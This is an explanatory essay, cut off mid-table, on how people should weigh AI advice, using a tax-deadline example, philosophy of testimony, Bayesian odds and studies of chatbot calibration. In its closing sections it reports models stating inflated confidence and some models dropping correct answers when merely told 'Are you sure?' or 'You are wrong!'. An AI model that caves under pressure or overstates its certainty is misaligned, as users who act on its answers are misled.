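# When to Trust Automated Advice: Checking the Process and Seeking Independent Confirmation

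## What trusting a machine's advice involves

Automated advice is a statement or recommendation from a computer system that a person uses in deciding what to believe or do. Examples include a satellite navigator's route and the output of software that matches symptoms to illnesses. The most general source is now the chatbot, which runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from huge quantities of text and generates new text in reply to a question. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) contrasts chatbots with many earlier decision-support systems, which gave bounded outputs such as a classification or a prediction. A chatbot produces open-ended prose, and people use it in their own reasoning much as they would a colleague's remark.

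Such advice is now common. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots, about a quarter use them every day, and six in ten read the AI summaries on search pages. Of all US adults, 42% search for information with a chatbot and 20% seek medical advice from one. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than a billion people use ChatGPT, and their largest category of use outside work is asking for information or clarification.

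Much of this use has consequences. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, sampled conversations from roughly 639,000 users in March and April 2026 and found about 38,000, or 6%, in which people asked what they themselves should do, including about money and law. Using a broader measure, the Social and Language Technologies Lab found in early results published by Anthropic that over half of Claude conversations involved people handing over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

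On one view, people who cannot see how a system works should base their trust in its advice on evidence they can check and on confirmation from sources that do not share its errors, and should give little weight to the system's own assurances. The main objection is that nobody can check everything. People take most of what they know from doctors, newspapers and reference books without checking it, and would know much less if they accepted only what they had checked.

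### The filing-deadline case

In an invented example, a small employer asks an AI assistant when a yearly tax filing is due. The assistant answers that the tax authority has extended the deadline by a month, and cites an official notice. If the answer is wrong and the employer waits, the filing will be late and the penalty will be 5,000. People do ask AI assistants about taxes. Anthropic (2026) recorded a surge of tax-related requests to Claude just before the US filing deadline of April 15.

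The employer can see a date, a few sentences of explanation and a citation, but cannot tell from the answer whether the assistant retrieved the notice before generating the date, or whether the date is right. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a "source barrier" in systems that answer without retrieving documents, where the user cannot easily verify the answer or estimate how trustworthy it is. Citations lower that barrier but do not remove it, because the system still gathers and summarizes the sources and may misrepresent them.

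Experience with the assistant is a limited guide to when to trust it. Karnatak and colleagues describe uneven failures that depend on context, so a system can do very well on one task and fail on a similar one. An employer who has had twenty good answers about payroll has no obvious way to tell that the twenty-first question is outside what the system does well.

### Epistemic dependence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig describes this predicament as it arises with human experts. He begins with things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. In such cases, one person, A, has evidence for a claim. A second person, B, lacks that evidence but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. Hardwig argues that B's belief is rational,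 and that B is epistemically dependent on A because B's reasons are worth something only if A's are.

B may rely on A without having carried out the inquiry that would produce the evidence. B may lack the competence to carry it out, be unable to acquire that competence, and be unable to assess or even understand the evidence A has gathered. Hardwig holds that B can be rational even when all of this is true, and argues that denying it leads to an absurd conclusion. In a complex society, the knowledge that bears on a person's beliefs exceeds what any one person could learn, so if belief on authority were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

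Hardwig also argues that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. In his view, they show only that A knows what A is talking about, and the case for the claim gets no stronger when B finds out about A's evidence. This is odd in the everyday sense of evidence, because if A is usually right, learning that A believes something makes it more likely to be true. Hardwig anticipates this objection and falls back on a weaker point, that B's reasons depend on A's and that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. This point is hard to dispute and is enough for most of his argument.

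In the filing case, the chain should run from the employer to the assistant, then to the notice, and then to the officials who set the date. If the assistant produced the date from patterns in old text without retrieving the notice, the chain doesn't reach anyone who knows the date. There is also a dispute over whether a machine can take A's place, with its output counting as testimony the way a person's word does. Robin Hill, in *Communications of the ACM*, lists the questions this raises, starting with whether the testifier has to be human.

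The employer can read a tax notice, whereas Hardwig's layperson could not read the physics behind his belief in relativity and doubted that any amount of study would change that. The adviser is harder to understand. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that many AI applications are essentially opaque because their computation is too fast and complex for any human to fully grasp how they reach a result. A patient who doubts a doctor can suppose that another doctor could follow the reasoning, but specialists may be no better placed than the employer to say why such a system produced one date and not another. The employer may therefore be able to inspect the subject but not the adviser, which matters a great deal for what kind of checking is worth trying.

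### Three grounds for believing the answer

In a later paper, Hardwig called a layperson's trust in an expert at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that it need not be. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have other reasons to think that the expert has good ones. Goldman gives the example of someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes who hears a nearby voice describe the make and color of each passing car. Believing the voice seems reasonable until the listener looks up and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and not facing the road. The listener then loses the reason for believing the descriptions, even though they have not changed.

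For a machine's answer, the reasons open to a person fall under three heads.

The first is the adviser's assurance, which is anything the system produces in support of its own answer, such as a stated confidence of 95%, a claim to have checked the official source, or a "yes" when the employer asks whether it is sure. Fluent, confident wording also reassures readers. Karnatak and colleagues cite research in which people took such wording as a sign of credibility even where it did not reflect accuracy. Goldman has the same doubt about human experts, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. An assurance also comes from the same system as the answer, so whatever made the answer wrong may also have made the assurance wrong.

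The second ground is evidence about the process, meaning how the system produced the answer and what supports it. The employer might open the notice and read the date, or look at a record of the pages the assistant retrieved. A citation can fall under either ground. An unopened citation is an assurance that support exists, but it becomes evidence once the employer has read the notice and found the date there. Karnatak and colleagues similarly ask designers to let users tell whether a source supports the specific claim, understand why the system selected it, and challenge the result. Otherwise, they argue, citations do not give users real access to the basis of an answer.

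The third ground for trusting the advice is that another source agrees. An accountant, the tax authority's telephone line or a second AI system may give the same date. How much this adds depends on whether that source could have detected a mistake. Goldman gives the example of a rumor, which becomes no more credible when two more people repeat it after hearing it from the same place.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between rival experts. The list also applies fairly well to the filing case.

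| Goldman's kind of evidence | Example in the filing case | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The assistant's explanation and the notice it cites | Process, if the employer can follow and check them; otherwise assurance |
| Agreement of other experts | An accountant gives the same date | Agreement |
| Appraisals and credentials | An outside body has tested and approved the assistant | Agreement |
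| Interests and biases | The assistant's maker earns money from late filers | Process |
| Track record | The assistant's success on past deadline questions | Process, seen from outside |

Credentials belong with agreement because Goldman treats a qualification as a sign that other experts accept the holder's methods and main beliefs. A track record is harder to classify because it is evidence of how reliable the process is but gives the employer no information about how the process works. For that reason, people who think a good adviser needs no inspection prefer to argue from it.

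Two employers might both follow an assistant's correct advice to file by a new date, one because they read the notice and the other because the answer looked official. A study that counted only how often people accept correct advice would score them equally, but the difference shows when the assistant is wrong. Karnatak and colleagues call reliance "warranted" only when it has adequate grounds, and contrast it with reliance that the interface has merely induced.

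### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If an adviser is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of question, the starting odds that its answer is correct are 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9 to 1. Dividing 9 by 9 + 1 turns these odds back into a probability of 0.9.

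The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives along with several equivalent forms, is

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. With H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

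Suppose the employer asks a bookkeeper at another firm, who has not consulted the same assistant, whether the deadline has moved. If it has, there is a 60% chance that the bookkeeper has heard and confirms it. If it has not, there is a 10% chance that the bookkeeper confirms it anyway, perhaps by confusing it with a different filing. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, which raises the odds from 9:1 to 54:1, or about 98%. If the bookkeeper has heard of no change, that is weaker evidence, but it still counts because the bookkeeper might well have known. The ratio is then 0.4 / 0.9, which lowers the odds to 4:1, or 80%.

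Evidence supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the assistant would reply "yes, I am sure" 95 times in 100 whether the date was right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1, however reassuring the employer finds the reply. Rereading the original answer also adds no evidence, because the starting odds already reflect it.

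The starting odds need as much care as the ratio, because the 90% has to be the assistant's accuracy on questions of this kind. An assistant might be right on 90% of tax questions in general but on only half of those where its answer reports a recent rule change. The employer would then start at 1 to 1, and the bookkeeper's confirmation would raise the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%, which is lower than the 90% the employer would have assumed before asking anyone. Low starting odds can have a much larger effect. In a worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a condition affects one person in 15,000, and certain features of the eye are ten times as common among people who have it as among people who do not. Someone with those features still has only about one chance in 1,500 of having the condition.

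### The limits of checking

Hardwig says people believe so much without evidence because "intellect is too small and life too short". He adds that someone who insisted on independence in every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. On his account, a rational layperson will normally defer to the expert, and may raise objections but must let the expert judge whether they are any good.

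Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose published article had 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups in different places then divided up the analysis. Many of the authors could not have explained how a given number in their article was produced.

Asking someone else does not end the dependence. If B asks C whether A is reliable, B then depends on C, which Hardwig describes as extending and refining reliance on experts. Koskinen makes the same point about science as an institution, where peer review and other quality controls require trust in the people who carry them out.

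Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, apply Hardwig's account to AI systems that gather and produce knowledge with little supervision. They want such systems to show their competence and to supply an audit trail, a record of the evidence, tools and criteria behind a conclusion. They also warn that the volume, speed and complexity of information may soon exceed what individuals can verify, leaving people to rely on AI systems to check the output of AI systems. Audit trails would be of little use if nobody had time to read them.

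Hardwig's argument still leaves room for checking. He lets a layperson refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or dishonest. He also notes that scientists repeat one another's experiments when the result is important and something about it looks suspicious. Most of the answers the employer gets from the assistant that week will meet neither condition, but this one arguably meets both, since 5,000 is at stake and the date differs from the usual one.

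## Whether a machine's word can be enough

The employer could put off filing simply because the assistant gave a later date. Whether that would be reasonable depends partly on an older question about what a hearer needs, besides a person's word, to be justified in believing it.

### Two theories of testimony

Philosophers call a statement testimony when someone takes it as a reason to believe what it states. Reductionists such as David Hume and Elizabeth Fricker hold that testimony has no authority of its own. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) defines reductionism as the view that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these must come from a source other than testimony, such as perception or memory. The hearer must also have no evidence that the statement is false or improbable.

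Non-reductionists such as Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge treat testimony as a source of justification in its own right. Burge, whom Goldman quotes, holds that people are entitled to accept any intelligible statement presented as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. This entitlement does not depend on experience of how often speakers are right. The view appeals partly because reductionism seems to demand too much, since nobody has personally checked enough statements to establish that people are generally reliable. Goldman is not convinced that this demand is impossible to meet. Small children hear adults talk about a cat or a toy that both can see, and may learn from this that speakers usually know what they are talking about.

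A reductionist thinks the assistant, like any other source, should be believed only if there is evidence that it is reliable. On this view, an employer who has no such evidence for questions about deadlines isn't justified in believing the date. The employer can't get the kind of evidence the child has, because the employer cannot watch the assistant look at the notice.

A non-reductionist has to decide whether the default covers machines. If it covers any intelligible sentence presented as true, the employer may start by believing the date. If it covers only what people say, the employer has no default reason to believe it. Even if the default covers machines, evidence about the source can cancel it. In Goldman's example, a passer-by states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, and whether to believe it depends a good deal on whether the passer-by is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old.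 An employer who knows that chatbots sometimes invent sources has this kind of evidence about the assistant. If the accountant gives the usual date and the assistant gives a later one, the employer has a default reason to believe each, so the default cannot settle which to believe.

### Trust and reliance

Some non-reductionists think the hearer's justification comes from the relationship between two people. On this "assurance view", a speaker who tells someone something vouches for it, and the hearer may believe it partly for that reason. Vouching here means that a person takes responsibility for the statement, and a chatbot's "yes, I am sure" resembles this only in its wording.

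Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in 1986. As Álvarez and Espinosa quote her, trust is accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will. People can feel betrayed by someone they trusted, but only disappointed by a device they relied on. They can also rely on a person without trusting them. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, describes a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows about the audits can rely on him to get the return right and still not trust him.

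Karen Jones, who developed Baier's account, concluded that trust "is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery". Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, reports a common view that people who say they trust a machine are trusting the humans behind it, just as people who trust a bridge are trusting those who built and maintain it. This view fits a chatbot less well because, although many people helped create the system and the text it learned from, none of them chose the employer's date or told the employer anything about it.

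### Testimony, instrument reading or something between

Freiman finds that the usual refusal to count machines as testifiers rests on three assumptions: a testifier must intend to inform, must be open to judgment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something people can trust. Fricker therefore calls automatic railway station announcements "fake testimony", though she grants that a traveler who learns that a machine produced the announcement still has the same basis for believing it.

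Freiman accepts that machines fail all three conditions, but thinks "instrument reading" is also a poor fit, because instruments give signs to interpret, while a chatbot produces sentences. He proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". To qualify, the output must state or imply a proposition, an AI must have generated it with no other human directly involved, and the user must experience it much as they would testimony from a person. Under his formal definition, someone gains knowledge this way if the proposition is also true. Taken literally, that is too generous, because the employer would gain knowledge from an assistant that made up a date and happened to be right.

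Speakers at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026) offered other classifications. John Greco set out four models, which treat a generative system as an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent or part of a group agent, and suggested that different models may suit different technologies. Ted Mark treated a language model's output as an indirect report of what some authority would say. On this account, the employer may believe the date if the tax authority has announced it, the assistant reliably reports what the authority announces, and the employer has good reason to think the assistant is reliable in this way. An advantage of the account is that it shows the employer is missing the third condition.

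Bell (2026) argues in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that new definitions do little to settle when people should rely on AI. He would leave the concept of testimony unchanged and model an AI as if it were a human testifier, applying answers from the human case where the two are similar and keeping track of where they differ. The employer could then use philosophers' work on choosing between two experts and ignore their work on sincerity.

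### Pritchard's argument from safety

Pritchard argues that a chatbot's word is not enough by itself under any of these descriptions. He grants that generative AI is reliable, meaning that its answers are very probably accurate, but intends his argument to hold anyway.

Pritchard begins with trust between people. A trustworthy informant, he argues, must at least believe what they present as true. He borrows the example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils should rely on what she teaches, but would feel betrayed if they learned that she believed none of it. In Pritchard's view, generative AI does not understand its own output and so cannot believe it, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. Cappelen and Dever, whose case Peter Graham examined at the UC Irvine conference, disagree. They argue that chatbots have minds and perform full-blown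 speech acts.

The rest of the argument does not need a verdict on machine minds, because it concerns the trust people place in objects such as cars and parachutes:

1. Relying on something is appropriate only if the outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily have failed to occur.
2. An outcome can be highly probable without being safe.
3. Knowledge also requires safety. Someone who knows a thing formed the belief in a way that could not easily have led to a false one.
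4. The answers of generative AI are usually right but could easily have been wrong.
5. Trusting generative AI is therefore inappropriate, and a belief that rests on it alone is not knowledge.

The parachute illustrates the second step. It opens 99% of the time, but a design flaw makes it nearly fail every time the skydiver pulls the cord. Pritchard thinks nobody would trust it, however often it opens.

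The lottery illustrates the third. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that their ticket has lost is almost certainly right but does not know it, because the belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know. Probability alone cannot explain the difference. A newspaper might misprint the winning number once in 10,000 draws, while a given ticket might win once in 10 million, so reading the newspaper would lead to error more often than relying on the odds.

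For the fourth step, Pritchard points to hallucinations, in which a system presents invented facts or nonexistent sources as real, and to cases where a system describes an image wildly wrongly after changes too small for people to see. At the UC Irvine conference, Nikolaj Pedersen drew a more limited conclusion from research on such images. He concluded that many true beliefs based on AI fall short of knowledge because they are unsafe.

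Pritchard does not advise people to stop using chatbots. Someone who expects hallucinations and checks for them can acquire knowledge with a chatbot's help, because the belief then has independent support. For example, an employer who reads the date in the notice itself no longer relies on the assistant alone.

The parachute is a weaker example than the lottery. Pritchard says skydivers carry a reserve because of how easily a single parachute could fail, rather than how often it does. But if each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, and the failures are independent, both fail only once in 10,000, so a skydiver who considered only probability would carry a reserve too. The employer can likewise decide using only the probability of an error and the size of the penalty. A 1% chance of a 5,000 penalty is an expected loss of 50, however close the assistant came to error on the other 99 occasions.

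Safety still matters to such a person for a different reason. The 99% may not hold for the next jump, since a parachute that nearly fails every time may well fail in colder weather or with a heavier jumper. If slightly different wording of the employer's question would have produced the old date, the assistant's general success rate is weak evidence about this answer.

### The reliabilist reply

Many scientists depend on computations that nobody can follow. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and survey every step of the justification it provides. They accept that most computer simulations are opaque to everyone. If justification required surveying every step, nobody could justifiably believe the results of those simulations.

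Their alternative is computational reliabilism, on which a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. They quote a comparison with espresso machines. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation of its results against measurements
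- robustness analysis, which tests whether models built in different ways give the same result
- a history of successful and failed implementations
- expert knowledge

Simpler forms of reliabilism require only that the process be reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. Durán and Formanek also require a researcher who considers a verification procedure reliable to be able to give reasons.

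Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and denies that high accuracy is enough. His example is a program that two computer scientists trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier tells two groups apart. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result did not come from fitting chance patterns in the data. Durán argues that the score still gives no reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal, because criminality depends on law and social conditions, and the developers built no knowledge of either into the system. He therefore adds two kinds of evidence to technical performance: how well a system incorporates the relevant science, and whether its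 results have survived testing and debate in the wider community.

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) treats hallucination as an inevitable by-product of how generative systems work, but argues that a reliable process can still justify belief in its results.

Durán and Pritchard disagree less than they seem to. Pritchard uses "reliable" to mean a high rate of success, while Durán means a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, which is closer to safety. Both would reject a system that has a good record but might often fail under slightly different conditions.

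An everyday chatbot may not meet Durán's standard, because people ask it about almost anything, whereas a simulation typically has a definite purpose and measurements to compare it with. Even specialized systems can be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which had some success in the United States but often disagreed with local clinicians in South Korea and Denmark. Reliabilism gives the employer good reason not to worry that the assistant is opaque, but the employer still needs evidence that it is reliable on recent changes to tax deadlines.

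### Human error and indifference to truth

People learn from accountants even though accountants make mistakes, but Pritchard argues that a machine's hallucinations are a different kind of error. A confused expert is trying to be accurate and a liar is trying not to be, while a hallucinating system is doing neither. He calls this "epistemic indifference", following Johan Fredrikzon.

This reply is flawed because safety concerns how easily an answer could have been wrong, and the reason for the error does not settle that. A conscientious but tired accountant could easily misremember a date. The creationist teacher does not believe what she teaches, yet by Pritchard's own account her pupils should rely on it. The newspaper in the lottery example passes his test because its staff take great care to print the right numbers. An assistant that retrieved the notice and checked its answer against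 it could likewise be safe on this question without caring about anything. Pritchard allows for this when he says that developers could make AI trustworthy as an object by removing the causes of unsafety.

His evidence for indifference is also incomplete. He observes that generative AI usually withdraws a false statement as soon as a user flags it, whereas a confused or deceitful person might defend it. But this shows indifference only if the system would withdraw a true statement just as readily. A system that withdrew false statements much more often than true ones would show some sensitivity to the truth.

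*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the defect differently, arguing that language models reliably pass on what people have worked out but have no access to the reasons behind it, so their output is only as good as the text they learned from. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) adds that an output's origin in human testimony supports it only if the process of correcting errors against the facts has survived selection and training. It predicts that models preserve the broad patterns of a practice more consistently than they preserve who the sources were, their exact wording or the facts that would defeat a claim. If that is right, the employer should expect the assistant to do better on how filing deadlines generally work than on who extended this one or whether a later notice withdrew the extension.

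The difference between those two questions makes it hard to give a single verdict on generative AI. "Asking a chatbot" can mean asking about a well-known fact or about a rule that changed last week, and the chatbot may or may not search official documents first. Relying on its answer could be safe in some of these cases but not in others.

### Letting an authority's word replace one's own reasons

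A much more permissive view starts from the fact that some advisers are more reliable than the people they advise. Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that the fact that an authority holds a belief should replace a layperson's own reasons on the matter, not be added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. The main argument for it is that someone who mixes their own judgment with that of a more reliable source will be right less often than someone who just follows the source.

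A calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose an adviser is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a deadline has moved, a layperson is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions:

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson right | 665 | 35 |
| Layperson wrong | 285 | 15 |

The layperson and the adviser disagree on 320 questions, and the adviser is right on 285 of those, or 89%. A layperson who always preferred their own view would be right 70% of the time instead of 95%, so preemption picks the better answer. But it ignores what disagreement shows about how confident to be. The adviser is right 98% of the time when the two agree and 89% when they do not. With 5,000 at stake, the expected loss from following the adviser is about 110 when they agree and about 550 when they disagree, so a phone call to the tax authority is much more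 worthwhile when the answer seems wrong to the layperson.

Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems qualify as epistemic authorities because authority requires a superior position on some subject, not beliefs. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that predictive accuracy gives a system genuine expertise. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that there can be artificial authorities but argues against preemption, in which their advice replaces the user's own reasons. A strong general record can lead users to assume that a system has already considered everything they know. Its errors are harder to spot than a human expert's, because it may not hesitate or visibly depart from accepted methods when it is wrong. A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favor of an unexplained diagnosis also loses those reasons without gaining any new ones.

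Lange would have users treat the output as one reason among others, and withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain where someone has validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees
- the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider

Otherwise, the user defers. This default brings the account close to preemption, whose defenders also let people drop an authority. For example, a patient whose doctor suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day should stop treating that doctor as an authority. In practice, the two views differ on how much has to go wrong before a person stops deferring. In the filing case, the first situation probably applies already, unless someone has tested the assistant on recent rule changes.

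### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Deferring to an authority requires finding one, and Goldman's five kinds of evidence carry over to machines unevenly.

Arguments can help a layperson who follows them and sees that they support the conclusion. They can also help a layperson infer expertise from performance, as when one expert answers every objection and the rival answers none. Quick, smooth replies are a poor guide to expertise even with humans, and they are almost no evidence of it with a chatbot, which can produce a fluent reply to almost anything. A layperson can still follow the argument when the supporting document is in plain language, as with a tax notice.

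It is easy to get a second opinion from another machine, but its agreement counts only to the extent that it could have caught the first one's error. When outside bodies test a system, the results can serve as credentials. These mean less than a person's credentials, because a chatbot that passes an exam may still fail at a closely related task.

Evidence of bias in human experts can be striking. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange suggests that artificial authorities escape social and economic pressure. This is true of the program at most, because the company that trains and sells it has its own interests, which a user can often find out.

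Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, since anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can now work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there that day will be able to see. Anyone can likewise see later whether a deadline was met, though the employer would need a record of many answers about deadlines, not just one.

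Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that laypeople can use these criteria as Goldman intends. To judge whether agreement among scientists is meaningful, for example, a layperson would have to know how much the scientists ought to depend on one another, which varies by field and takes expertise to assess. Levy concludes that people can use the criteria only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so those who start with bad sources will choose badly. The employer is fairly well placed, having good reason already to believe the tax authority about its own deadlines, and can extend that trust to the assistant's date if it matches what the authority has published.

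## What a system's assurances about itself are worth

The employer's easiest next step is to ask the assistant whether it is sure of the new deadline. Whether the reply should change the employer's mind depends on how often the assistant would give the same reply if its date were wrong.

### When an assurance counts as evidence

If an assistant adds "I checked the official notice" to 80% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the phrase is no evidence that an answer is correct. The same is true of a "yes, I am sure" that the assistant would give whether it was right or wrong.

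Now suppose the assistant produces the phrase only after retrieving a notice, and that retrieving it prevents most errors. Of its 1,000 answers about deadlines, 900 are correct, and the phrase accompanies 80% of those but only 20% of the 100 wrong ones. The phrase is therefore four times as likely to accompany a correct answer as a wrong one, which raises the odds that an answer is correct from 9:1 to 36:1, a probability of about 97%. An answer without the phrase deserves less trust than the average answer, since 180 such answers are correct and 80 are wrong. Both assistants use the same phrase, so the employer can't tell from it which one produced the answer.

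A stated confidence can be more useful because it varies from answer to answer. An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a calibrated assistant gives 500 answers at 95% confidence, of which 475 are correct, and 500 at 65%, of which 325 are correct. It is right 80% of the time overall, so the starting odds that an answer is correct are 4 to 1. The assistant states 95% for 475 of the 800 correct answers and 25 of the 200 wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.75. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 19 to 1, or 95%. This matches the stated confidence, so the employer can take such an assistant's figures at face value.

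Calibration is not enough, though. An assistant that attached "80%" to every answer and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its figures would not help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. Researchers use a statistic called AUROC to measure how well stated confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

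### Checking a gauge against itself

In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), the philosopher Jonathan Vogel describes a driver who believes her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and infers from these two beliefs that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. A broken gauge would have passed the same test, because she checked each reading only against a belief she had formed from that reading.

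Vogel meant this as a problem for reliabilism. The driver's gauge happens to be reliable, so a simple reliabilist has to grant that she knows the tank is full whenever it reads full. Every later step looks like ordinary reasoning, yet her conclusion that the gauge is reliable seems unjustified.

Stewart Cohen, in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), argued that the trouble affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. In his example, a table looks red, so someone concludes that it is red, and therefore that it is not a white table under red light. The inference is valid, but it would not reassure anyone worried about the lighting. Non-reductionism, which lets people trust testimony by default, faces the same difficulty. An employer who may believe the date by default could then infer that the assistant got it right,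 and after twenty such inferences, that it is a good source on deadlines.

One reply is that some self-trust is unavoidable. People can test their eyesight only by using their senses, and their reasoning only by reasoning. Thomas Reid accepted this about human faculties, but he also thought it ridiculous to settle a doubt about a man's honesty by asking the man. These positions are compatible because having to start with some trust in a faculty does not mean trusting it more each time its own use seems to confirm its reliability. People also do not have to rely on this kind of trust when they can compare an instrument with something else. The driver could fill an empty tank and watch the needle, and the employer can read the notice.

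Unlike the gauge, a chatbot generates its second reply afresh, so that reply may contradict the first. Asking a chatbot to confirm its answer could therefore reveal some errors, and experiments can measure how many.

### Stated confidence

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using a preregistered analysis plan. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard material, such as law-school logic puzzles, and underconfident on easy science questions, a pattern also found in people.

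One test shows the effect of difficulty. A model received a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at death, and stated the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability. On the one-year version, the hardest, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. Over the whole test, the five models marketed as reasoning models did very well, with an average confidence of 53.5% against a true 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% against a true 52.8%.

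Newer models vary just as much. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who guessed at random among four options and stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

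The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a system could score well simply by answering most questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence on every question, it would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was clearly better, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

At the other extreme, small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) give close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). Their stated confidence is therefore almost worthless as evidence that an answer is correct.

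Very capable models can also give badly wrong estimates of their own ability on problems near its limit. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After the researchers removed flawed or already solved problems, 87 remained. The stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model produced nine.

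The model's estimates still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. High ratings were therefore about 2.7 times as common among the conjectures it settled as among those it didn't. A rating of "at least 75%" would have helped someone choose which problems to try first, but would have badly misled anyone who took it literally. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, and forecasting may be harder than judging a finished answer.

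### "Are you sure?"

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then challenged every answer, right or wrong, without offering any argument. In separate trials, the challenge was "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" The table gives the number of correct answers out of 200.

| Model | At first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
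|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

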